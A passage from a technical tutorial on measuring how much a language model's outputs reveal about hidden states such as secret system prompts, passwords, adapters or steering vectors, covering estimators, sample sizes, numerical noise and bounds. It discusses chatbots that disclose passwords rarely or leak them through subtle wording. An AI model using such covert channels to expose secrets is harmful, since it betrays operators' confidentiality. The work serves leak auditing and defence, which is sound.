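The ratio bound is also too loose for very small leaks. When "river" and "lake" are in dispute, measuring the release probabilities against a reference of one half each gives a bound of 0.0073 bits. The budget b is only 0.000022 bits, and the token reveals 0.000014 bits. Small positive and negative log-ratios nearly cancel in the mutual information, but the ratio bound uses only the largest one. So bT is the more useful check for the adapters, and all 15 estimates were well below it.

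An estimate can pass this check and still be too low. If the program failed to update its posterior, it would report a leak of zero, which satisfies any bound. The check could also miss an error in the noise, because the bound and the posterior rely on the same noise formula. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani warn against rounding a very small signal variance down to zero, since the program would then add no noise to that part of the vote. The posterior update would also ignore that part, so the estimate could stay below bT while the real leak exceeded it. To catch this, the experimenter has to compare the noise the program adds with the amount the formula requires.

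## How many samples are needed: small leaks, rare leaks and long outputs

A hundred sessions were enough to measure a leak of 0.000061 bits from the 128 adapters, but four answers from the Lisbon chatbot were too few to distinguish a leak of 0.351 bits from zero. The number of outputs an experimenter needs depends mostly on the estimator and on how evenly the leak is spread over the outputs. If the experimenter can list every hidden state and score each output under all of them, the remaining error comes mainly from which outputs the model happens to write. An incomplete list causes a different error, which more samples do not reduce.

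### How far one log-ratio can stray

With K equally likely states, p(y) is the average of K probabilities, and p(y|s) is one of them. The average is at least p(y|s)/K, so no log-ratio can exceed log K. For eight hotel chains the limit is 3 bits, so a log-ratio of 3.5 bits would mean there is a bug.

There is no lower limit, but very negative values are rare. Take all the texts whose probability under s is at most e⁻ᵗ times their average probability. Adding up over those texts gives

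P(log-ratio ≤ −t nats) = Σ p(y|s) ≤ e⁻ᵗ Σ p(y) ≤ e⁻ᵗ

The probability that the log-ratio, measured in bits, is −t or lower is at most 2⁻ᵗ. On average, then, at most one text in 1,024 can give 10 or more bits of evidence against the true state. If 20 texts in 1,000 do, the scores are wrong.

Together, the two limits keep the standard deviation of a log-ratio below √((log₂ K)² + 4.2) bits. This bound is 3.6 bits for eight states and 10.2 bits for 1,024. For a standard error of 0.1 bits, about 1,300 outputs are therefore always enough with eight states, and about 10,400 with 1,024, however long the outputs are.

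Having the model's probabilities greatly reduces the number of samples needed. *Memory Complexity of Estimating Entropy and Mutual Information* (Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz, 2024) reviews the case where a statistician has only samples from an unknown distribution. To estimate the distribution's entropy to within ε, the number of samples must grow roughly as n/(ε log n) + (log n)²/ε², where n is the number of possible outcomes, which is enormous for paragraphs of text.

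The posterior-entropy estimator, which subtracts the entropy of the posterior from that of the prior, does better still. It averages the log-ratio over the hidden states that could have produced the text, so its variance is never larger than the log-ratio's. It always lies between 0 and log K, so its standard deviation is at most (log K)/2.

### Small leaks

A standard error of 0.1 bits is useless if the leak is a thousandth of a bit. To see what small leaks require, take two equally likely states, A and B, whose probabilities for any text are nearly equal. Let A give a text 1 + δ times its average probability, so that B gives it 1 − δ times. The derivation is simpler in nats, where

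ln(1 ± δ) ≈ ±δ − δ²/2

The posterior probability of A is (1 + δ)/2. The log-ratio is therefore close to +δ slightly more than half the time (for positive δ) and close to −δ otherwise. These values average δ², and subtracting δ²/2 leaves δ²/2. Averaged over texts,

I ≈ ½ × mean of δ²

variance of the log-ratio ≈ mean of δ² ≈ 2I

If the leak is 0.001 nats (0.0014 bits), a typical sample has a log-ratio of about +0.045 or −0.045 nats. This is about 45 times the size of the average we want to estimate, and the positive and negative samples almost cancel.

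The posterior-entropy estimator contributes about δ²/2 for each text, which is never negative, so nothing has to cancel. Its variance depends on how much δ² differs between texts. In a long text, δ is roughly the sum of many small pieces of evidence, one from each token, so a Gaussian distribution is a reasonable approximation if no single token dominates. The variance of δ² is then twice the square of its mean, which gives

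variance of the posterior-entropy estimator ≈ 2I²

For a relative error of 10 per cent, the standard error must be 0.1 × I. The log-ratio estimator needs 2I/(0.1 I)² = 200/I outputs to reach this, or 200,000 outputs for a leak of 0.001 nats. The posterior-entropy estimator needs 2I²/(0.1 I)² = 200 outputs, however small the leak is.

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, found the same pattern in a related problem, estimating the KL divergence between two normal distributions whose means differed by a tenth of a standard deviation. The true divergence was 0.005 nats. The standard deviation of a single log-ratio was 20 times that value, and the standard deviation of half the squared log-ratio was 1.42 times that value. The formulas above predict 20 and 1.41.

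Half the squared log-ratio only approximates the divergence. When Schulman moved the distributions further apart, to a divergence of 0.5 nats, it was 25 per cent too high on average. He therefore recommends another estimator, r − 1 − ln r, which is unbiased and never negative. To estimate a leak, r would be p(y)/p(y|s). If a text is much less probable under its own state than on average, r is enormous, and so is the estimate. Amini and colleagues had this problem with GPT-2. For a divergence that the other estimators put at 6.76, r − 1 − ln r averaged 6.28, with a standard deviation of 2.54 compared with 0.16 for the plain log-ratio. The posterior-entropy estimator is also never negative, but it can't exceed log K.

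More states can make a small leak easier to measure. If the evidence about each of K states varies independently, each text supplies many separate measurements of how much the probabilities differ, and the variance falls to about 2I²/(K − 1). With the 128 adapters, a single session therefore had a relative error of about 12.5 per cent, compared with 141 per cent for two states.

The figure of 200 outputs assumes that the evidence is spread fairly evenly over the texts. If only one text in 100 carries any evidence, the average leak can still be 0.001 nats, but the experimenter needs roughly 30,000 outputs.

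### Numerical noise looks like a leak

Any error that moves the candidates' scores apart makes the posterior look more informative than it is, which is a weakness of the posterior-entropy estimator that the log-ratio lacks. A random error in δ is as likely to be positive as negative, but its square is always positive, so these errors add up instead of cancelling.

If each text's log-likelihood has an independent error with a standard deviation of σ nats under each state, the average estimate is too high by

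σ² (K − 1) / (2K) nats

which is σ²/4 for two states. Suppose the error is 0.005 nats per token and independent from token to token. Over 300 tokens σ is 0.087 nats, and the bias is 0.0019 nats. A true leak of 0.001 nats would then appear as 0.0029. With 200 outputs the standard error would be only 0.0003, so the result would look precise while being almost three times too high.

The same noise lowers the average log-ratio by the same amount, to −0.0009 nats in this example. This agrees with the earlier finding that, apart from sampling error, applying a wrong scoring rule to every candidate can only lower the log-ratio estimate. A clear gap between the two estimators is therefore a sign of noise, but the log-ratio varies so much that detecting the gap takes far more than 200 outputs.

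This kind of noise comes from rounding. Computers round the results when they add floating-point numbers, so the order of the additions affects the total. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) explains that a program may split a long sum differently depending on how many texts it processes together. The same text under the same prompt can then receive slightly different scores.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured the effects in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They varied the type and number of processors and the batch size (the number of texts processed together). In one example, the word "know" had a probability of 49.75 per cent in one run and 46.64 per cent in another, a difference of 0.09 bits at a single token. This difference is probably larger than usual, because the example comes from a point where the two runs chose different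 words. The runs used BF16, a common 16-bit number format that stores only 7 bits of each number's fraction. The variations were smaller with FP16, which stores 10 bits, and almost disappeared with the 32-bit format FP32.

Generating text in one program and scoring it in another can make the estimate worse. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) tested this with the same weights, a temperature of 1 and no top-p trimming, which are the settings recommended above for measuring a leak. It reports that the difference between the two programs' scores for a whole response grew with the response's length in BF16, and that the mismatch was about 24 times smaller in FP16.

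The simplest remedy is to compute in FP32, although Yuan and colleagues note that this doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation, which uses 34 per cent less memory than FP32. Another option is software whose results don't depend on the batch. If such software gives exactly the same token probabilities when scoring as when generating, even BF16 causes no error, because the model drew its tokens from those same rounded probabilities.

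An experimenter who can't remove the noise can score every text twice, with different batch sizes. For two states, let L₁ and L₂ be the values of ln[p(y|A)/p(y|B)] from the two runs. For a small leak, L₁L₂/8 has the same average as δ²/2. Independent errors cancel from the product on average, whereas squaring L from a single run would keep them. Errors that are the same in both runs remain.

### Rare leaks

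Suppose a chatbot has one of 1,024 equally likely passwords in its system prompt. It states the password once in 10,000 replies, and its other replies don't depend on the password. Each disclosure reveals 10 bits, so the mutual information is 10/10,000, or 0.001 bits per reply.

An experimenter who samples 10,000 replies will see one disclosure on average, but the probability of seeing none is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. If there are none, every log-ratio is zero, and so are the estimate and its standard error, so the experimenter would report no leak and no uncertainty. With exactly one disclosure, also about 37 per cent likely, the estimate happens to be right, and with two it is twice the true value.

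The posterior-entropy estimator doesn't help because it also gives either 0 or 10 bits for each reply. The relative error is about 1 divided by the square root of the expected number of disclosures. A relative error of 10 per cent therefore requires 100 expected disclosures, or a million replies.

A different chatbot could leak the same 0.001 bits by slightly changing the wording of every reply. A single reply from it would be practically useless for guessing the password. If the first chatbot sent a million replies a day, it would reveal the password to about 100 people daily. The average is the same for both because it multiplies the size of a disclosure by its probability. The accuracy of the best guess doesn't make the first chatbot's leak obvious either, since it rises only from 0.098 to 0.108 per cent.

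The largest observed log-ratio does distinguish the two chatbots. In 10,000 replies, it would be about 0.2 bits for the chatbot with the slightly altered wording, and 10 bits for the other if it disclosed the password at least once. The experimenter should report this maximum and read the reply that produced it. Another useful figure is the share of replies for which one candidate has a posterior probability above, say, one half. It estimates how often a reader would have good reason to name the secret.

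If none of N replies discloses the secret, the disclosure rate could still be as high as about 3/N, at 95 per cent confidence. For 10,000 replies, that is about one in 3,300. If a full disclosure reveals 10 bits, disclosures the sample missed could contribute at most about 0.003 bits to the leak. It is therefore far better to report "no disclosures in 10,000 replies, so at most about 0.003 bits from full disclosures" than "0 bits, with a standard error of 0".

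An experimenter can also use token probabilities to look for rare disclosures directly. They can write out some plausible ones, such as "The password is" followed by the word, and compute their probabilities under the prompt that contains that password. If 50 different complete replies have a total probability of 0.00006, the chatbot discloses the password on average at least six times in 100,000 replies, since other wordings can only add to that total.

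Importance sampling is a more systematic way to do this. The experimenter draws half the replies from the normal chatbot and half from an altered version told to reveal its password, then weights each reply by its probability under the normal chatbot divided by its average probability under the two versions. Because half the replies come from the normal chatbot, no weight can exceed 2. If the altered version reveals the password half the time and, when it does, uses the same wordings in the same proportions as the normal one, about 300 replies instead of a million would give a relative error of 10 per cent. In practice the wordings will differ, and any kind of disclosure that the altered version never makes remains as hard to find as before.

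### Long outputs, one token at a time

For a text of several tokens, the sum over the vocabulary introduced with the Lisbon chatbot rests on this formula:

I(S;Y) = mean of Σₜ KL( p(·|s, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ‖ Σₛ′ p(s′|y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) p(·|s′, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

The first distribution is the next-token prediction under the true state, and the second is the average of the predictions under all the states, weighted by the posterior.

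In the GPT-2 experiment mentioned earlier, Amini and colleagues sampled 4,000 continuations of each of 512 film-review openings, 2 to 8 tokens long, from the model trained to write favourable reviews. They then estimated that model's KL divergence from the version before that training, using 1, 5 or 10 continuations per estimate. The table shows the standard deviations of the estimates.

| Estimator | 1 text | 5 texts | 10 texts |
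|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log-ratio | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Distinct texts, weighted by their probabilities | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| r − 1 − ln r | 2.54 | 1.13 | 0.79 |
| Sum over the vocabulary | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Summing over the vocabulary roughly halved the variance, so about half as many texts would give the same precision. With K possible hidden states, the program must compare K next-token distributions at each position, but this takes no more scoring runs than the plain log-ratio, which also needs K.

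The improvement can be far greater for small leaks. In the film-review experiment, the two models differed a lot, and the difference was clearer in some texts than in others. Suppose instead that a text has 300 tokens, each with only two possible values, and that the first value has a probability of 50.13 per cent under state A and 49.87 per cent under state B. The whole text leaks about 0.001 nats. The table shows the relative error from one text and the number of texts needed to reduce it to 10 per cent.

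| Estimator | Standard deviation of one estimate, relative to the leak | Texts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | 45 times | 200,000 |
| Posterior entropy | 1.4 times | 200 |
| Sum over the vocabulary, true state | 5% | 1 |
| Sum over the vocabulary, averaged over both states | 0.1% | 1 |

The last row averages the divergence at each position over the hidden states, weighted by the posterior. Estimates will vary more on real text, because some positions reveal much more than others and some texts have more of these positions. This is the only remaining variation, since the estimator no longer depends on which way the evidence happens to point. Summing over the vocabulary doesn't remove numerical noise, which makes this estimator too high for the same reason it makes the posterior-entropy estimator too high.

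The method can also detect some rare leaks without sampling them. If the password is a single token with a one in 10,000 chance of starting a reply, the sum over the vocabulary at the first position includes it. Every sampled reply then gives the correct 0.001 bits, even if none contains the password. But if the chatbot first writes "The password is", and is equally likely to do so under every prompt, those three words reveal nothing, and the estimator detects the leak only in the one sample in 10,000 that starts with them.

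### Why the total levels off

If the hidden state stays the same, a longer text can't keep revealing information about it at the same rate. As the posterior concentrates on the true state, the mixture in the formula approaches the prediction under that state, so the divergence between them shrinks towards zero. The total information revealed can't exceed the prior entropy.

The earlier chatbot answers "yes" with probability 0.9 under one secret and 0.1 under the other. One answer reveals 0.53 bits, two reveal 0.74, three reveal 0.86 and five reveal 0.96. Multiplying the one-answer figure by five would give 2.66 bits, which is more than the 1 bit the secret contains. The password chatbot's total leakage also levels off, but much later. 10,000 replies written with the same password reveal 6.3 bits, not 10.

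A figure in bits per token therefore means little without the length of the text. Two chatbots may both reveal all 3 bits about a hotel chain in 500 words, even though one reveals them in the first sentence. Plotting the total against length is more informative and takes no further scoring, because the program can compute the posterior after every token. Jerpelea's documents are an exception, since the direction keeps changing and each change adds new information for the text to reveal.

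Once the total has levelled off, summing over the vocabulary may no longer give the best estimate. If almost every text identifies its state, almost every log-ratio is close to log K, so there is hardly any variance to remove and the summing can add some. Suppose a chatbot favours hotel chain A or B with equal probability and always writes two words. Half the time both words are the name of its chain. Otherwise it writes "Try" and then the name. Every text reveals the chain, so every log-ratio is exactly 1 bit. The sum over the vocabulary gives 0.5 bits for the first word, since the chatbot names its chain there half the time. For the second word it gives 0 if the name has already appeared and 1 bit if it hasn't. The total is therefore 0.5 or 1.5 bits. Its mean is still correct, but its standard deviation is 0.5 bits, compared with 0 for the log-ratio.

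This example contradicts a theorem of Amini and colleagues, cited earlier for the Lisbon chatbot, that summing over the vocabulary never increases the variance. The theorem is true for a single token, but in a longer text the terms at different positions may offset one another, because a text that reveals its state early has nothing left to reveal later. The proof ignores this dependence when it replaces the text with independent copies, one for each position, and then treats them as a single text again. This error doesn't affect the proof that the estimator has the right mean, or the halved variance in the GPT-2 experiment, which was measured directly.

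Summing over the vocabulary suits texts that reveal only a small part of the secret, and posterior entropy suits those that reveal most of it. The experimenter should choose between them using a separate trial run, because choosing whichever gives the smaller error bar on the final data would favour estimates that happened to miss a rare leak.

### Error bars when outputs are related

Dividing the standard deviation by √N gives the right standard error only if the N observations are independent. Tokens in the same text aren't independent, so the experimenter should add up each text's terms and treat the total as one observation. Texts that answer the same question aren't independent either, because the question affects how much they all reveal. Answers about where to stay may reveal the favoured hotel chain much more than answers about the weather, whatever words the chatbot chooses.

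Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes the standard correction for test scores. It treats related observations as a cluster and adds up their deviations from the overall mean before squaring:

standard error = (1/n) √[ Σ over clusters (Σ within cluster (xᵢ − x̄))² ]

Here n is the total number of observations. Deviations within a cluster cancel if its members are unrelated, and add up if they tend to err in the same direction. Miller found that the corrected standard error was 3.05 times the uncorrected one on a reading test with several questions about each passage. The ratio was 1.88 on a mathematics test that asks the same questions in many languages, and 1.10 on another reading test.

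Suppose an experimenter asks the hotel chatbot 50 questions and samples 20 answers to each. The average leak per answer has a standard deviation of 0.1 bits across questions, and the estimates from individual answers to the same question have a standard deviation of 0.3 bits. The table compares this design with two others.

| Questions | Answers to each | Uncorrected standard error (bits) | Correct standard error (bits) |
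|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 0.010 | 0.017 |
| 50 | 200 | 0.003 | 0.014 |
| 500 | 2 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Sampling ten times as many answers to the same 50 questions barely improves the estimate, while spreading the original 1,000 answers over 500 questions improves it a lot. Better estimators have the same limit. For example, summing over the vocabulary might remove most of the 0.3 bits of variation within a question, but it can't remove the differences between questions.

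These figures apply if the 50 questions represent the much larger number that customers might ask. If the chatbot will only ever receive those 50, the differences between them add no error, and the standard error for 20 answers to each is 0.3/√1,000, or 0.0095 bits.

Outputs that share a hidden state also form a cluster if the experimenter generates them under, say, 20 states chosen at random from 1,024, even if the program scores them under all 1,024. If the experimenter instead generates outputs under every state, in proportion to the prior, only the variation within each state contributes to the error. When every question is paired with every state, the clusters are the questions, each containing the answers from all the states.

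The formula needs a reasonable number of clusters. With only five questions, it tends to underestimate the standard error, and more answers to those five won't fix that. The same problem applies to a student model trained on one teacher's number sequences, since 10,000 sequences from one cat teacher come from a single choice of hidden state.

To find out whether a defence reduces a leak, the experimenter should test the chatbot on the same questions with and without it, and calculate the standard error from the per-question differences. Miller recommends this for comparing models, because questions that are hard for one are usually hard for the other. If the leaks with and without the defence vary equally across questions and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing them halves the variance of the estimated difference.

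## Hidden states too many to list

So far, the calculations that used a model's own probabilities have averaged over every possible hidden state, so p(y) was exact. Many secrets have too many possible values to list. The hotel website might have a language model write a new secret prompt for each customer, or an experimenter might draw a steering vector at random from a continuous range. Nobody can score a reply under every prompt that language model could write. The experimenter can still sample prompts from it and score the reply under those, but p(y) is then only an estimate, and its errors don't average out.

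### Sampling the marginal likelihood

The standard method is nested Monte Carlo, which puts one sampling procedure inside another. For each of N outputs yₙ, written under hidden state sₙ, the experimenter draws M further states from the prior, called contrasting states, and computes

I ≈ (1/N) Σₙ [ log₂ p(yₙ|sₙ) − log₂ ( (1/M) Σₘ p(yₙ|sₙₘ) ) ]

The average inside the second logarithm is an unbiased estimate of p(y), but its logarithm is too low on average. Suppose the true p(y) is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. The mean of the two logarithms is −1.74, while log₂ 0.5 is −1. The logarithm curves downward, so the mean of the logarithms is below the logarithm of the mean (Jensen's inequality). Because the formula subtracts this logarithm, it overestimates the leak on average.

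To find out by how much, let r be the ratio p(y|s)/p(y) for a randomly drawn contrasting state. Its mean is 1, and the average of M such ratios has variance Var(r)/M. Since ln(1 + x) is roughly x − x²/2 for small x, we get

bias ≈ (mean of Var(r) over outputs) / 2M nats

Suppose a generator can write any number of secret prompts, half of which make a chatbot answer "yes" with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.1. One answer reveals 0.531 bits about the prompt. Here r is either 1.8 or 0.2, with variance 0.64, so the bias is about 0.46/M bits.

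The error reverses direction if the true state is added to the contrasting ones, so that the inner average covers M + 1 states. *A Unified Stochastic Gradient Approach to Designing Bayesian-Optimal Experiments* (2019) calls this version prior contrastive estimation. The table shows the average result of each version for the yes-or-no chatbot.

| Contrasting states, M | Contrasting states only (bits) | True state included (bits) |
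|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.268 | 0.266 |
| 2 | 0.900 | 0.359 |
| 10 | 0.582 | 0.488 |
| 100 | 0.536 | 0.526 |

The second version is too low for a simple reason. Imagine shuffling the M + 1 states into a numbered list and asking a reader which number produced the reply. The formula gives the exact mutual information for that question, averaged over random lists. If K is the number of the true state and L the list, the chain rule gives

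I(K;Y|L) ≤ I(K,L;Y) = I(S;Y)

The last step holds because K and L affect the reply only through the state they pick out. This setup also gives a ceiling of log₂(M + 1) bits, since choosing among M + 1 numbered states takes at most that many. *Deep Adaptive Design* (2021) derives the ceiling directly from the formula, using the same argument that limited a log-ratio to the log of the number of states when all of them are listed.

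### A 20-bit secret that measures as 10 bits

The ceiling matters when a secret is large. Suppose the secret is one of 2²⁰ (about a million) equally likely passwords and the chatbot repeats it exactly in every reply, so the leak is 20 bits. With 1,023 contrasting passwords, almost certainly none matches the reply, so the inner average is 1/1,024 and the estimate is 10 bits. The error bar is close to zero because nearly every reply gives the same result.

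Doubling the number of contrasting passwords adds only 1 bit. Even with about a million of them, the average would be 19.2 bits, because some draws would repeat the true password.

Leaving out the true state is no better here. If the model would write this password with probability 2⁻⁶⁰ under every other secret, the estimate is 60 bits. If that probability is zero, the estimate is infinite. Goda, Hironaka and Iwamoto (2019), in *Multilevel Monte Carlo estimation of expected information gains*, warn that the inner average can be numerically zero, especially when M is small. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) calculates in logarithms to prevent this, as we did with log-sum-exp for the Lisbon chatbot. Logarithms fix the numerical problem, but the 60-bit estimate is still wrong.

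The problem is visible in the bias formula only through the variance term. For the password, r is 2²⁰ once in 2²⁰ draws and almost zero otherwise, so its variance is about a million. The bias is therefore of order 1/M only when M is well above a million.

Steering vectors pose the same difficulty when they vary in many dimensions. If only the strength of a known vector is uncertain, a grid of a few dozen strengths is enough, without nested sampling. But if a vector has ten independent coordinates and a text narrows each to a quarter of its range, the text reveals 2 bits per coordinate, or 20 in total. Only about one random vector in a million then falls within all ten narrowed ranges.

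### What accuracy costs

The experimenter chooses both N and M. The variance of the estimate falls as 1/N and the bias as 1/M, while the number of scoring passes, T, is about N × M. If the experimenter raises N but leaves M at 10, the yes-or-no estimate converges to 0.582 bits instead of 0.531. With a full list, sampling error was the main concern, but here the estimate also has this bias, which the standard error doesn't include.

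*On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues, 2017) shows that, for smooth functions, the error falls fastest when N is proportional to M². The typical error then falls as T^(−1/3), compared with T^(−1/2) for ordinary sampling. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes 1,000 times as many passes, rather than 100 times as many.

For the yes-or-no chatbot, getting the total error down to 0.01 bits takes about 80 contrasting prompts for each of 13,600 answers, or 1.1 million passes. Getting it down to 0.001 bits takes about 1.1 billion passes.

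The logarithm isn't smooth enough near zero to meet the conditions of the general theorem. But *On the Pitfalls of Nested Monte Carlo* (2016) tested the logarithm of an inner average in a simple model with a known answer, and the errors fell at the predicted rate.

Short answers avoid this extra computation. If a chatbot outputs only "yes" or "no", the experimenter can estimate the average probability of each answer once and reuse those two estimates for every sample. Rainforth and colleagues prove that this restores the ordinary rate whenever the output has a fixed, finite number of possible values. Reusing estimates helps little with paragraphs, because almost every sampled paragraph is new.

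### Drawing states that could explain the text

Most contrasting passwords are wasted because they have nothing to do with the reply. Importance sampling draws the states from a proposal q(s|y), which favours those that could explain the text, and corrects for this with weights:

p(y) ≈ (1/M) Σₘ p(y|sₘ) p(sₘ) / q(sₘ|y)

For a secret prompt, the proposal could be a language model that guesses the prompt from the reply. Calculating the weights requires the probability of each guess under both the guessing model and the prompt generator. The experimenter can get these probabilities if both are language models that provide them.

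Suppose the proposal copies the password from the reply half the time and otherwise draws one at random. With ten proposals and the true password included, the average estimate is 19.9 bits, compared with 10 bits from 1,023 blind draws. The ceiling has risen because the true state now has a weight too:

log-ratio ≤ log₂(M + 1) + log₂ [ q(s|y) / p(s) ]

With no proposals, M is zero and the right-hand side equals the estimate. The estimate's average is then the prior entropy plus the mean log-probability that a guesser gives to the true secret. This is the lower bound we used for borrowed probabilities in the Chameleon games.

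Morgulis and Hewitt search for the steering vector that makes a text most probable, and that vector could serve as the centre of a proposal distribution. Goda and colleagues describe a similar method that concentrates the draws around the best-fitting value. They note that it can greatly reduce the number of contrasting states needed, but doesn't change how fast the computation grows as the target error shrinks.

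A proposal can also miss likely states. Suppose many differently worded prompts would produce the same reply, and the guessing model never proposes a group of them that accounts for half of p(y). If the estimate uses only contrasting states, it will be 1 bit too high, however many guesses the experimenter draws. Mixing in random draws from the prior eventually removes the error, but it may take as many draws as before.

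### Spending few contrasting states on most outputs

Multilevel Monte Carlo changes how the experimenter divides the work. With 1, 2, 4 and 8 contrasting prompts, the average estimates for the yes-or-no chatbot are 1.27, 0.90, 0.69 and 0.60 bits. The last value can be written as the first plus three corrections:

0.60 = 1.27 − 0.37 − 0.21 − 0.09

The experimenter estimates the first value from many answers, each with a single contrasting prompt, and each correction from a separate group of answers. To estimate a correction, they score an answer under a set of contrasting prompts and take the logarithm of the average score. They then do the same for each half of the set and compare the mean of those two logarithms with the logarithm for the whole set. The corrections become smaller and less variable as the sets grow, so only a few answers need the large sets, which take more computation.

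Goda and colleagues prove that this can restore the ordinary rate. A randomised version removes the bias by choosing the size of the set at random and dividing the correction by the probability of that choice. In *Efficient Debiased Variational Bayes by Multilevel Monte Carlo Methods*, Ishikawa and Goda (2020) include mutual information among the quantities that could benefit.

The proof requires a limit on the higher moments of p(y|s)/p(y), so that the ratio doesn't take extreme values too often. The password chatbot meets this condition because its list of passwords is finite, which makes every moment finite. But the mean cube of its ratio is about 10¹². Almost every correction would be zero, but the rare one in which a contrasting password matched would be enormous. Removing the bias on average therefore doesn't solve the rare-leak problem.

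### Two bounds from one matrix of scores

The experimenter can compute the lower estimate from the same scores as the upper one by adding the true state to the average. Reporting both shows how far the sampled marginal can be trusted. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) uses the lower bound as its training objective and suggests computing the upper bound afterwards to check that the lower one is tight.

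For the yes-or-no chatbot with ten contrasting prompts, the lower and upper bounds are 0.488 and 0.582 bits. Their biases nearly cancel, so the midpoint of 0.535 bits is close to the true value of 0.531. The midpoint is a useful estimate only when the bounds are close together. For the password, they are 10 and 60 bits, which is too far apart. Both bounds hold on average but not necessarily in every experiment, so each needs its own error bar.

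The experimenter can save work by reusing states. They draw N prompts, generate one reply under each, and score every reply under every prompt. The scores form a square matrix with the true pairs on the diagonal, and each reply has the other N − 1 prompts as its contrasting states. With 1,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens and replies of 100 tokens, scoring each pair from scratch means processing 1.1 billion tokens. If the program stores each prompt's keys and values and reuses them for all the replies, it processes about 101 million.

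Reusing prompts doesn't change the average of either estimate, but it makes the errors for different replies depend on the same prompts. *Sample Recycling Method* (2021), which studies nested simulation in finance, found that standard nested sampling tended to converge faster than a method that reused one set of inner samples. The usual standard error ignores this dependence. Several independent matrices would give an error bar that accounts for it, but ten matrices of 316 prompts each use about as many scores as one of 1,000 and lower the ceiling from 10 bits to 8.3.

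Oyama and colleagues used a small part of such a matrix. To test their empty-prompt shortcut, they scored each of 9,691 responses under ten prompts taken from other pairs in the dataset, or about 97,000 of the 94 million possible mismatched pairs. They left out each response's own prompt, which pushes the estimate up on average.

Their approximation of mutual information uses an empty prompt for p(y). It also averages over responses from a dataset instead of responses the model wrote, so it doesn't measure how much the model's own responses reveal. With an exact p(y), using the model to score the dataset's responses would give a lower bound on how much those responses reveal about their prompts. If an empty prompt or ten sampled prompts replace the exact average, the result is no longer a bound in either direction.

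Oyama and colleagues also tried half the variance of the log-ratios as an estimate. This resembles the small-leak formula, in which the information is half the mean squared log-ratio. They warn that the estimate requires responses to depend only weakly on prompts. Across the 26 models, its correlation with the mean log-ratio was only 0.15, even when both used the same sampled p(y).

The responses depend strongly on the prompts. For eight models that Oyama and colleagues list, the mean log-ratios on their main dataset range from 68.5 to 112.4. If these are in nats, as is usual, that is roughly 100 to 160 bits. Real prompts are long and varied enough to contain that much information. But an estimate from a full matrix of their 9,691 pairs, including the diagonal, could not exceed 13.2 bits.

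### What a sample can certify

A cleverer formula can't remove this limit if it has only samples to work with. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any method that turns N sampled pairs into a lower bound on mutual information. They require the bound to be correct at least 99 per cent of the time for every possible distribution. They prove that, with at least 50 pairs, such a method will with probability 0.96 or more return at most

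2 ln N + 5 nats

For 10,000 pairs this is 34 bits, and for a million it is 47. The exact constants matter less than the logarithmic growth, which means that certifying a few more bits takes several times as many pairs.

The proof resembles the birthday problem. If a generator chooses evenly among many more than N² prompts, N draws will probably all be different, as they would be with a trillion times as many prompts. A valid method therefore has to allow for the smaller number of prompts, and mutual information can't exceed the entropy of a choice among that many. In the password example, 1,024 random passwords have a 61 per cent chance of containing no repeats. With 2³⁰ possible passwords instead of 2²⁰, the chance would be over 99.9 per cent. A sample without repeats therefore can't establish which number of passwords the chatbot chooses from.

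The theorem doesn't apply when the experimenter has a complete list of candidate states with known probabilities, because they no longer have to be right for every distribution. They know p(s) and p(y|s) for each state, so no unseen state can change p(y). If they score a reply under all 2²⁰ passwords, the first log-ratio is already 20 bits. They need more replies only to measure how much the leak varies between replies.

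Knowing p(y|s) without the list of hidden states isn't enough in general. The model's probabilities show how a given prompt affects a reply, but not how many prompts the generator can write or how often it repeats itself. McAllester and Stratos also consider an analyst who knows the joint distribution exactly but can only sample from the two marginal distributions. The certified bound is then at most ln N, though they call this setting "arguably awkward".

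The log N limit applies only to distribution-free bounds. An experimenter who can compute the generator's probability for each prompt knows more than the samples show, and can use the guesser's lower bound to certify far more than log N. The claim then depends on the generator actually using those probabilities.

An experimenter could instead divide all possible steering vectors into eight regions and measure how much a text reveals about which region the vector is in. McAllester and Stratos note that the mutual information between continuous variables is the largest value that any such division into bins can give. Apart from estimation error, the result therefore never exceeds the information the text reveals about the vector itself. But the likelihood of a region is an average over all the vectors in it, so the numerator of the log-ratio must now be estimated by sampling too.

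### Reasoning the reader never sees

The same thing happens when a model reasons privately before it answers. Let R be the hidden reasoning. The probability of the visible answer is

p(y|s) = Σᵣ p(r|s) p(y|r,s)

The possible lines of reasoning are far too numerous to sum over, so the experimenter samples some under each secret prompt and averages the answer's probability across them. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of this average is too low on average, which lowers the estimated leak. The logarithm of the estimated p(y) is also too low on average, which raises the estimated leak. The net error can have either sign, so an estimate built from two separate averages is not guaranteed to be an upper or lower bound on the leak.

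Suppose a chatbot has secret A or B with equal probability. Its reasoning ends in "yes" with probability 0.9 under A and 0.1 under B, and its answer matches that conclusion with probability 0.95. The table shows the average result of several calculations.

| Calculation | Result (bits) |
|---|---|
| True information in the answer | 0.42 |
| One line of reasoning for p(y\|s), very many for p(y) | 0.03 |
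| Very many for p(y\|s), one random secret and line of reasoning for p(y) | 1.61 |
| One new line of reasoning per secret, with the same two scores used in both places | 0.24 |
| Reasoning and answer scored together | 0.53 |
| Answer scored after its recorded reasoning under both secrets | 0 |

The 0.24 bits are a valid lower bound because the experimenter treated both secrets the same way. Errors in the scores can then only lower the average log-ratio, as with the wrong sampling rule for the Lisbon chatbot. The same holds for a random list of prompts that includes the true one. The bound fails if the experimenter reuses the reasoning that produced the answer when scoring the true secret but not the other one, because that reasoning makes the answer more likely.

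Scoring the reasoning together with the answer gives an upper limit. Both are then ordinary text with known token probabilities, and by the chain rule

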